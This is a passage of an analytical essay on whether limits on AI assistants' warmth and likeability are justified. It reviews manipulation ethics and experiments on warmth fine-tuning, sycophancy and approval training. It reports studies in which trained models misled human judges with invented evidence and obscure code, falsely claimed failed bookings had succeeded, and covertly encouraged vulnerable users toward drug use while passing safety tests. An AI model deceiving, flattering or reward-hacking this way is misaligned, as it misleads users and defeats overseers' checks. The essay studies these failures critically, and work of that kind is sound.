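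The objection is easy to accept when a model states falsehoods. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) regard deception as harmful in itself because it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. An assistant that claimed to have a brother would be deceiving the user in this way. It is harder to judge a reply that contains nothing false, such as "That sounds like a miserable week. I think you should apologise."

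Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya. The first is to charm her into wanting to please him. Whether his charm or the sympathetic reply counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

Manipulation is often defined as influence that bypasses reason. If that means avoiding deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the sympathetic reply isn't manipulative, because the user reads it and can think about it. A looser definition requires only that the influence be hidden. The user can see the tone but may not notice that it makes the advice seem sounder, so whether the reply is manipulative depends on whether the tone itself or only its effect has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*,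 rejects this definition because people can recognise manipulation while it is happening. House buyers may know why an estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies. If any non-rational influence counts, the warm tone is manipulative, but so is dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone would accept.

A different approach treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or another faulty state of mind. Even true sentences can give the user a false belief if their warm tone suggests that somebody has been worrying about the user's week. But if the tone suggests only that the assistant will try to help, the user's conclusion is correct as long as the developer has trained it to do so. Some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation, though a warm tone exerts little pressure unless the model turns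 cold when the user disagrees.

Klenk proposes an indifference criterion, under which influence is manipulative if the influencer aims to be effective and didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons. The criterion can apply without anyone's intention, based on the function the method serves. A sympathetic sentence would be manipulative if a company tested many tones and kept the one that brought users back most often, but not if the company chose that tone because upset people follow advice better when it begins with some acknowledgement. An auditor would have to examine how the company selected the tone, because a transcript wouldn't show that.

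This fits the concern about approval training well, but it may also cover harmless influence. Klenk gives the interview outfit as an example of such influence, yet most candidates choose their clothes for the effect on the interviewer. Klenk could answer that a suit reveals a reason, that the candidate takes the job seriously, but a developer could say much the same about a courteous assistant.

An entirely truthful reply can still be manipulative, but warmth alone doesn't make it so. To help determine whether warmth informs people's reasoning or exploits it, researchers could give them good and bad advice, each in both a plain and a warm tone. If warmth helps people understand the advice, it should increase their acceptance of good advice more than bad. If it increases acceptance of both equally, the tone itself is swaying them.

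Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong, either. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless special circumstances excuse or outweigh it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm one another's insecurities and get past awkward moments. This is a good defence of a kind word about a miserable week, but a weaker one of a tone that a company has tuned to keep people talking.

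### What users would lose

People often like an answer simply because it helped them, as Meta's data on hearts suggest, so a developer who limits likeability may also limit usefulness. Goodhart's law weakens this objection, because approval becomes poorer evidence of quality once developers train for it.

Warmth may also do good directly, by making people more willing to describe a problem they need help with or to persist with a lesson. If so, a colder model will help fewer people. *The Best AI Has a Personality* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gives the example of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Khanmigo asks students questions instead of giving them answers, and the essay credits its warmth and patience with keeping students engaged.

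The essay offers no measurements, and its example partly supports the other side. A student with homework due tomorrow would probably rate a tutor higher if it handed over the answer. Khanmigo's designers seem to have kept the warmth and given up some approval, which is close to what supporters of a moderate limit want. Disclosure can also benefit the company more than the user. Kirk and colleagues list it, along with longer conversations and higher ratings, among the rewards a model might use social cues to obtain. More disclosure is therefore a good sign for a counselling service but a more ambiguous one for a company that profits from personal data.

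A limit might be wrong even if it made users better off. Competent adults are entitled to decide what they enjoy and which risks they take. A developer that withholds warmth from them for their own good is being paternalistic, because it substitutes its judgment for theirs. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, complain of a "latent paternalism" in AI, the assumption that what is good for some people is good for everyone. But they are criticising today's polite, agreeable assistants, and a uniformly warm model can be as paternalistic as a uniformly cool one.

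Supporters of a limit might reply that choosing a cooler tone wrongs nobody, because a model must have some tone. But that doesn't excuse choosing a tone for its power over users, whether the developer wants to keep them or improve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices. In its example, a job candidate on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, and uses this as cover for bumping a rival out of the door. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the deliberate push.

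A better reply to the charge of paternalism is to let adults choose. A plain default with an optional warmer setting overrides nobody's choice, provided that users know how warmth might affect their judgment. Some limits also aren't paternalistic, because they protect people other than the user, such as a sister who never agreed to let a chatbot take her brother's side against her.

Some users may also leave a careful company that makes its assistant less likeable. If they move to a rival with weaker safeguards, total harm could rise. Cai and colleagues report that some people have turned to "uncensored" open models because mainstream ones frustrated them. MacAskill and Davidson regard competition, including over user satisfaction, as a central objection to their own view that developers can improve the world by choosing a model's character well.

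A limit on likeability could increase total harm if enough users left for a more harmful rival. Suppose the limit cuts an assistant's harm per user by 20 percent, and the rival does three times as much harm per user as the assistant did before the limit. Total harm then rises only if more than about 9 percent of users switch. If the rival is no more harmful than the original assistant, the limit can't increase total harm, however many users leave.

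MacAskill and Davidson think that some beneficial changes would have very little downside. An assistant that encouraged users to reflect on their values might mildly annoy them, but not enough to make them change products. People are still forming their expectations of AI assistants, so the ones they use now may influence what they want later. A rule that applied to every company would make switching less attractive, though it would have little effect on models that people run themselves.

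### Personality as a safeguard

Some critics of a limit think that personality is part of what makes a model safe. In *Giving LLMs a personality is just good engineering*, Goedecke explains that the initial training on text produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of writing, including racist abuse and insecure code. Further training gives it the personality of a helpful assistant, and its good behaviour is part of that personality. Goedecke compares this to a person who could throw a cup of coffee at the wall but isn't the kind of person who would. Removing the personality might therefore remove the good behaviour too.

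The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar argument in an essay against a proposed US law that would bar minors from AI companions. It argues that no filter can anticipate every turn in an open-ended conversation, so the model needs stable dispositions that carry over to new situations. It adds that a well-designed character can restrain the eagerness to please that comes from training on human ratings.

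But a model can have a stable personality without being charming. MacAskill and Davidson would say that even an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character. Goedecke accepts that some models are more tool-like than others, but maintains that even those models converse and offer opinions as a person would. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that a model's character can erode in long conversations, so having one doesn't guarantee safety. The argument is a good reason not to remove a model's personality, but a weaker one not to reduce its warmth. It does suggest testing for side effects when reducing warmth, since Goedecke warns that developers who change one part of a personality can't fully control what else changes.

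A model with a cold manner could be less liked and still be trusted more than it deserves, because people may take an impersonal style as a sign of objectivity. A flat tone doesn't make a model more accurate. Cai and colleagues make a related complaint about current assistants, whose stock phrases pass on values "under the guise of an illusory objectivity". Combining a plain tone with clear statements of uncertainty would help, but developers would still need to measure whether people trusted the model too much.

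If both warmth and coldness can mislead, perhaps developers should ignore how much people like a model and target the features that do harm, as the Foundation for American Innovation argues. In its view, a model that flatters its users, simulates romance and tries to stop them from logging off is dangerous because it has the wrong personality, while a warm model that sets boundaries can be safe. A cap on likeability would penalise the safe model, and it might miss a manipulative one that people disliked.

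This is a strong argument against capping likeability itself, but it doesn't rule out limits on particular features. Its main weakness is that harmful features may be hard to separate from attractive ones. The same essay says that "sometimes the thing that makes a model kinder also makes it dishonest". Knox and colleagues describe a further problem that they call unconditional amiability. A model with this trait always likes its user and never shows anger or contempt, even when it corrects a mistake or refuses a harmful request. It can do this without flattering anyone. Knox and colleagues suspect that people who get used to it could become less tolerant of friction with other people, though they haven't tested this.

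Developers can target only the features they know about. A widening approval gap can be a sign that they have missed one, so likeability is worth measuring even if nobody sets a limit on it.

### Positions in between

Kirk and colleagues propose judging a model by its effects on a user's psychology over time. Their approach, socioaffective alignment, means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. They mainly want to prevent social reward hacking, in which a model uses social cues to gain short-term rewards while harming the user's long-term well-being.

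They describe three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need. For competence, a model has to balance what the user wants now against growth that may be uncomfortable. It might make an answer slightly harder to get so that the user doesn't lose a skill. For autonomy, people need to make their own choices while an assistant keeps shaping their preferences. For relatedness, the comfort of an AI companion has to be weighed against the possible harm to human relationships if someone gets used to company that never requires compromise.

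Socioaffective alignment, as Kirk and colleagues propose it, would allow an AI model plenty of warmth but not let it use that warmth to prolong a conversation for the company's benefit. The approach is less helpful in close cases, because Kirk and colleagues leave open how to weigh present against future well-being and admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. The Foundation for American Innovation also calls for socioaffective alignment, even though it opposes laws against AI personas, so people who accept the term can still disagree about what it requires.

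A simpler rule is that an assistant should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and Anthropic asks for something close to this in its guidance for Claude. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them.

But a friend's warmth is better evidence of goodwill than a model's. Listening to someone's troubles takes a friend time and effort, and Knox and colleagues note that people find it draining to express emotions they don't feel. An AI companion could display such emotions indefinitely without that strain. Users who judge a model's warmth as they would a friend's may therefore overestimate its goodwill.

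Tool-like design avoids the comparison with friendship. Goedecke quotes the writer Nathan Beacom, who wants Anthropic to stop giving its AI a human name, stop simulating relationships and feelings, and present the AI as an impressive but imperfect statistical tool. Dahlgren imagines such a design in *Let LLMs be LLMs*. The screen carries a notice like the warning on a cigarette packet. Ten blocks of text appear at once, each with a number between 0 and 1, and the chatbot calls itself "this large language model".

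Dahlgren thinks such a chatbot might give people a better idea of what language models are. But Dahlgren calls a ban on human-like assistants unfeasible for now, and worries that a difficult interface would exclude people who aren't skilled at writing prompts. Users might also mistake the numbers, which seem to show the probability the model assigns to each text, for the chance that the text is true.

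Cai and colleagues depart furthest from the agreeable assistant with their antagonistic AI, which is deliberately disagreeable, critical, interrupting or rude. It might compete against users, argue with their beliefs, or attack their behaviour, appearance or character. The researchers suggest seven possible benefits: resilience, catharsis, entertainment, personal or collective growth, self-reflection, stronger ideas and social bonding.

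The researchers tried antagonistic models themselves. One described a personal difficulty to GPT-4, whose sympathetic reply and list of suggestions led to more conversation but no relief. An antagonistic model replied dismissively that there were better things to do, and the researcher put down the phone and turned to other matters. Another researcher regularly brainstorms with a system called Debbie Downer, which harshly criticises every idea. In the same trials, however, a model told one of them that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea".

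Because of such risks, they want users to give informed consent, designers to consider a user's state of mind, and the system to explain its purpose or present the antagonism as role-play. They accept that even a well-informed user who can stop at any time might suffer psychological harm. Their evidence is their own trials and a design workshop with 17 participants, so the benefits have yet to be tested.

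Antagonistic AI also needn't be less liked. Workshop participants enjoyed designing it, and hobbyists have built home assistants modelled on GLaDOS, the sarcastic computer in the *Portal* games. A rude model isn't necessarily honest either, since the proposed techniques include guilt-tripping and gaslighting. The most useful part of the idea for ordinary assistants is probably arguing with users. A model can dispute the man's account of the birthday dinner without insulting him.

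### The four factual premises

Both sides could agree that deceiving users is wrong and that kindness has value, and still disagree about a limit. Much of the remaining dispute turns on four factual premises:

1. The features that make a model liked lower its accuracy. If they don't, a likeable model does less harm, although misplaced trust could still make its ordinary errors more costly.
2. Liking a model increases its influence. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity, but this doesn't isolate warmth. Kirk and colleagues cite studies in which people took advice more readily from those they felt close to, but the advisers were human.
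3. Users don't correct for that influence. Many people discount what a charming salesman tells them. If they do the same with a charming assistant, its charm may add little to the weight of its advice.
4. Limits help more than they cost. A ban on pleas to stay when a user says goodbye might cost almost nothing. A flat tone might cost a great deal if it stops a distressed person from asking for help, or sends that person to a less careful product.

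## Experiments that make models warmer, colder or more eager for approval

Researchers can test whether likeable features make a model less accurate by changing its manner, asking the old and new versions questions with known answers, and counting each version's errors. They don't need to recruit any users. Much of the recent work responds to one such experiment, which Ibrahim and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026.

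### Retraining five models to sound warmer

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection, containing 3,667 replies. They balanced the sample between factual, creative, technical and other requests, and included refusals, so that training wouldn't push a model towards one kind of task. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

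The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four smaller open models, training the finished models further to imitate the warm replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much better each reply fitted after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said", and they also asked human raters. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after its second pass.

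The test questions came from four existing sets, with 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the set. After warm training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In a plain summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

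The researchers then added a personal remark to each question, or a mistaken guess such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same messages.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
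| A remark about how much the answer mattered | 7.42 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.87 |
| An expression of sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| An expression of deference to the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A false belief also made the original models less accurate. The table doesn't show this because it includes only the additional errors of the warm versions.

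### Seven points or thirty?

The paper's abstract reports much larger increases in error rates, of "+10 to +30 percentage points" over the original models. The average rise was below 10 points on all four question sets. The simple average of the four is 6.8 points, and the 7.43 figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and question sets.

The paper doesn't show how it calculated the larger range, which probably covers the worst combinations of model and message. Losses varied widely between models. In a chart comparing three of them, the warm GPT-4o's losses stay below 10 points, while those of Qwen-32b, a mid-sized open model, exceed 20. The larger range also appeared a year earlier in the preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. In Oxford's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim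 and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which gives only the top of the range and changes percentage points into a percentage.

A fair summary is about seven extra errors per hundred for ordinary questions, and eleven or twelve when the user is sad or mistaken. A figure of thirty is at best an extreme case.

### Checks on the result

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers tend to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect on errors from 7.43 points to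 6.99.

In the most informative check, cold fine-tuning, the researchers had the replies in the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained three of the five models on them. Errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13, depending on the model and the message. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of them. In the preprint, which tested only two models this way, the figure was around 90 percent.

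Finally, the researchers asked three models to be warmer through a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) instead of fine-tuning them. This also tended to raise error rates, by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

These checks can't separate the effect of a warm tone from that of mild agreement, because the warm replies were meant to contain validating language as well as empathy and an informal style. A model that has learned to open by affirming the user may keep doing so when the user is wrong. The cold replies have the same problem, because they dropped both friendliness and validation. But agreement can't be the whole explanation, since errors also rose on the trivia questions, which gave the model no opinion to endorse.

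It is also unclear how far the result applies to today's assistants. All five models date from 2024, and large companies use longer training that can reward accuracy as well as tone. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this, but they expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs. They also point out that people may rarely combine a factual question with a personal disclosure in one message, which would reduce the danger. However, companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than the experiment did, and this could increase it.

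### The same training without the warmth

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued that the Oxford study lacked an obvious control, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of public source. One version of the data kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and a third matched the tone to the topic.

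Training on the original replies lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across the three models and the trivia, misconception and medical questions, about as much as the 5.9 points lost after training on the warm ones. Both studies used these question sets, though in somewhat different formats. Warm replies lowered accuracy slightly more than the original ones for Llama and Qwen, and clearly less for DeepSeek. This suggests that most of the loss came from retraining a small model on chat logs.

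But if retraining itself caused the damage, cold fine-tuning should have done similar damage, and it didn't. There are three possible reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold training only on their three largest models, which may withstand retraining better than models with 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. Rewriting replies to be direct may also have made them better training examples, which would hide some of the harm from retraining. Neither team ran a tone-neutral control on the larger models, which would settle much of the disagreement.

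A second experiment by Shi and colleagues fits their title less well. They fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and this time the warm versions kept nearly all their accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. But the three warm models' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. When the tone varied with the topic, the corresponding scores fell by 8, rose by 20 and fell by 6. Warmth applied to everything may therefore have made the models less honest even where it didn't reduce their knowledge. This experiment had no tone-neutral version either, so it compares only two styles.

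Their tests with system prompts gave mixed results. A prompt asking for warmth everywhere lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73 to 62 percent. It raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because its detailed instructions also helped the model reason. But it halved the same model's medical reasoning score.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models role-play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and counted how often each character endorsed a user's opinion. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters endorsed more opinions, but in the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, they endorsed fewer. The result in the nine models partly reflects how agreeableness was measured, because the questionnaire counts avoiding conflict as part of it. Most models also agreed with users less when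 playing a character than when answering as a plain assistant.

### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the agreement

Some of the trouble may start when developers describe kindness in a way that includes agreement. The AI graders studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues came to reward unwarranted agreement this way. Another AI model had written their instructions from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness were to reward answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony were to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

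The researchers then trained copies of a small model, each with a grader that followed one set of instructions. For 20 values picked as likely to cause trouble, copies whose grader favoured the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test conversations, against 36.9 percent for copies whose grader favoured its opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points. Among randomly chosen values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Still, the experiment suggests that developers could take the simple precaution of deleting any requests for agreement from a grader's instructions on warmth.

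Another option is to change how users write in the training conversations. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. The four models they trained this way became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests. This shows that a model can be warm and still refuse, but Cheung and Yang didn't test whether it would correct a mistaken user.

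The best evidence on current models comes from prompting. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored eight models from 2026 on two scales. The sycophancy scale counts failures to hold a justified position, undeserved praise and similar faults. The other counts replies that ignore or distort what the user has shared, or that override the user's choices. A simulated user argued a case over five messages, reacting to each answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26 to 64 percent of conversations, and 94 percent of the failures that the grader cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

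Telling the models to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic but also colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from failing 64 percent of the sycophancy conversations to 7 percent, while its failures for coldness rose from 5.5 to 42 percent. For GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy fell from 27 to 3 percent and failures for coldness rose from 1 to 16 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues then tested four models with a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it reduced sycophancy to 25 percent for Gemini and 8 percent for GPT-6-Astra, and none of the four models ignored users' feelings more often.

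The researchers adjusted that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. It also left 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did. But it shows that a developer can remove much of a current model's sycophancy without making the model colder, though the rest may be harder to remove without losing some warmth.

### Models trained to win approval

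Two experiments from 2024 trained models directly for approval rather than for a particular tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary approval training makes answers better or only more convincing. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a short program.

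Before and after training, people judged whether the model's output was correct, with three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program. When the reward came from Chatbot Arena votes, approval of the answers about passages rose by 9.4 points. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in either case. On questions about passages that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 47 percent of its answers before and 70 percent after. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 points.

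According to the judges' comments, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. None of these tactics involved charm. The experiment is about as direct a measurement of an approval gap as anyone has made, though the models were small (7 billion parameters) and the judges were in a hurry.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests, rather than using human ratings. They chose this reward because they had found that students usually checked code with two or three easy cases. Companies now do much of their training with rewards that a program can check. That ought to help, but an automatic check as shallow as a hurried person's encourages the same tricks.

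In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a company training an assistant on its users' thumbs-up ratings, with another language model playing the users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when they were told about the failure, and after training the assistant either claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave higher ratings when the assistant encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

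The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2 percent of the users in the drug-taking and similar conversations rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations reduced it more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

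The simulation made targeting easy because the susceptible users came with background details that marked them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. A real assistant would have to work this out from ordinary conversation. But many assistants now keep notes on their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The rise was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. This shows that models change their answers to suit the person, though not that they target vulnerable users.

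Later work suggests that approval training plays a smaller role. Training on real users' heart reactions made Meta's assistant bubblier, a much milder effect than inventing bookings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was present before any training on preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy had risen by 27 to 35 points at an earlier stage, when the models learned from example answers.

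Three of the four increases occurred in one model, OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in the same model, six ways of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers all raised sycophancy at least as much as the original recipe had. Training only on the preferred answers raised it less than half as much.

Wen and Williams showed what can happen when a developer optimises hard for approval that a model can win by misleading people. Yang and colleagues studied the effects of three ordinary training recipes, so the results don't conflict. But they weaken the case for only dropping approval as a training target, because the model would keep any sycophancy it learned from the example answers. If other chatbots wrote some of those answers, approval training may still have shaped them indirectly.

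### Does being likeable make a model less accurate?

The answer depends on which likeable feature a developer adds. Agreeing with users lowers accuracy whenever they are wrong. Several experiments found that warmth can lower it too, but the drop ranged from more than 20 points to roughly zero, depending on the model and the examples. This range suggests that the drop is more a side effect of crude methods than an inevitable result of warmth. None of these experiments tested human-like design apart from tone and role-play.

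Even a modest loss of accuracy would matter if warmth also makes people more trusting. In the earlier invented example, users of a charming assistant that was right 90 times in 100 made 12.5 mistakes, while users of a plain one made 15. If the charming assistant's accuracy fell by 7 points, its users would make nearly 18 mistakes. A drop of more than about 3 points would erase its advantage.

Preserving accuracy doesn't remove the danger either. The models that Wen and colleagues trained were right about as often as before, but people became worse at telling when the models were wrong. A test that only counts a model's errors can't detect that decline.

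## Short experiments on what people like and what it does to their judgment

Researchers usually study how a model affects its users' judgment through short experiments. They recruit paid volunteers online, randomly assign each of them to one version of a model, and then ask what they think of the model and of the topic they discussed. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the model rather than from the people.

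### How often models take the user's side

Such an experiment is a poor guide to ordinary use unless everyday assistants flatter people about as much as the experimental one does. Cheng and colleagues therefore began by testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or advice columnists had already answered. An AI grader marked whether each answer endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

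The human advisers endorsed it 39 percent of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48 percent higher, and 49 percent higher across all three of its test sets. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the 49 percent as a relative increase, calling a chatbot "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's view.

The figures are percentage points, not relative increases. The chart in the published paper labels each model's bar with its distance from the human 39 percent, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the range as 38 to 55 points. The models' average on these requests was therefore about 87 percent. The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of the three sets' results (48, 51 and 47). The human rate on one of those sets was zero, so no relative increase could be calculated for it.

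The 87 percent figure is easy to misread because it excludes answers that took no explicit side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. When Cheng and colleagues counted every answer, two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed users less often than the human advisers did.

The set with a human rate of zero came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models cleared the poster in 51 percent of them, about the same as a coin toss would. The models often disagreed with the forum, but the set included no people the forum had sided with, so it can't separate flattery from poor judgment.

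A test of a newer model in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It uses 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cleared both parties in 25 percent of the disputes when it had no special instructions, and in 63 percent when told to please the user. Sometimes nobody is at fault, so clearing both parties isn't always flattery. But users learn very little from being cleared if the model would also have cleared the other party.

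### How much agreement should change someone's mind

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example of this. A chatbot is likely to agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and also with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

Probability theory gives the right response to such an answer. A person's odds of being right should change by the ratio

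$$\frac{P(\text{model agrees} \mid \text{user is right})}{P(\text{model agrees} \mid \text{user is wrong})}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fair adviser agrees with people 80 percent of the time when they are right and 30 percent of the time when they are wrong. Someone who began 50 percent sure should be 73 percent sure after hearing it agree. If a flattering adviser agrees 95 percent of the time with people who are right and 85 percent of the time with people who are wrong, its agreement should raise that person's confidence only to 53 percent. Anyone who mistakes the flatterer for the fair adviser ends up 20 percentage points too sure. Flattery would not harm the judgment of users who knew how often a model agreed with everyone and discounted its agreement accordingly, but the experiments suggest that most people don't discount it nearly enough.

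### Higher ratings for worse advice

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments using disputes that Reddit voters had already judged, unlike the personal conflicts in the live chats. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which the voters had blamed the post's author and GPT-4o had not. Some read GPT-4o's defence of the author, and others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten, on the researchers' instructions, to reach the voters' verdict.

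The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an endorsing reply than after a critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
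| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The imagined disputes showed an approval gap in the full sense, because people gave higher ratings to the endorsing replies, which left them further from the voters' verdict. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an endorsing one.

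The effect on judgment was larger than the effect on ratings. The confidence intervals for the live chats imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3 for users' ratings of answer quality and 0.6 for their belief that they were in the right. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random user of the endorsing model would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical model about 59 percent of the time, and would feel more in the right about 67 percent of the time. A developer who tracked only the ratings would see a small improvement and miss the larger change in users' judgment.

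One explanation for the effect is that endorsing answers rarely consider the other person's view. In the live chats, fewer than 10 percent of the endorsing model's replies mentioned how the other person might see things, and the critical model's replies did so much more often. Cheng and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis and didn't test whether it caused the effect.

The live experiment compared two models that were equally biased in opposite directions, a weakness that affects all of its numbers. Whatever the user described, one model had instructions to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the one-point difference in conviction may come from the second model persuading innocent people that they were at fault. Some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking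 a model that condemned them, rather than liking flattery.

The endorsing model was more realistic than the critical one. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed the users at rates much closer to the endorsing model's than to the critical model's. So the experiment roughly compares a typical 2025 assistant with a stern one that no company sells. It doesn't show what would happen with an assistant that criticised people only when they deserved it.

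### Does liking the adviser make the advice stronger?

Two details of the imagined disputes bear on whether people's liking for a model gives it influence, and the first is the style of the replies. The researchers had GPT-4o write a second version of each reply, with the same content but in the casual, intimate voice of a close friend. The friendlier voice left ratings and judgments of the dispute much the same. It also made no detectable difference to how far people trusted the adviser's ability or whether they would use it again.

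The only exception was trust in the adviser's morals, which endorsement raised by 0.57 points less when the adviser sounded friendly than when it sounded machine-like. The confidence interval almost reaches zero, so the result could easily be chance, but it suggests that a friendly reply that also takes the user's side may seem a little less sincere.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a model's style is unlikely to prevent the harm. That is a fair inference for a single written reply, but the experiment didn't test a model that claims feelings or a life story, or one that a person has confided in for months.

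In the experiment with 801 people, the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the texts were identical. People who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the author's morals 1.09 points more. But the reply moved their judgment no further than that of people who knew an AI had written it.

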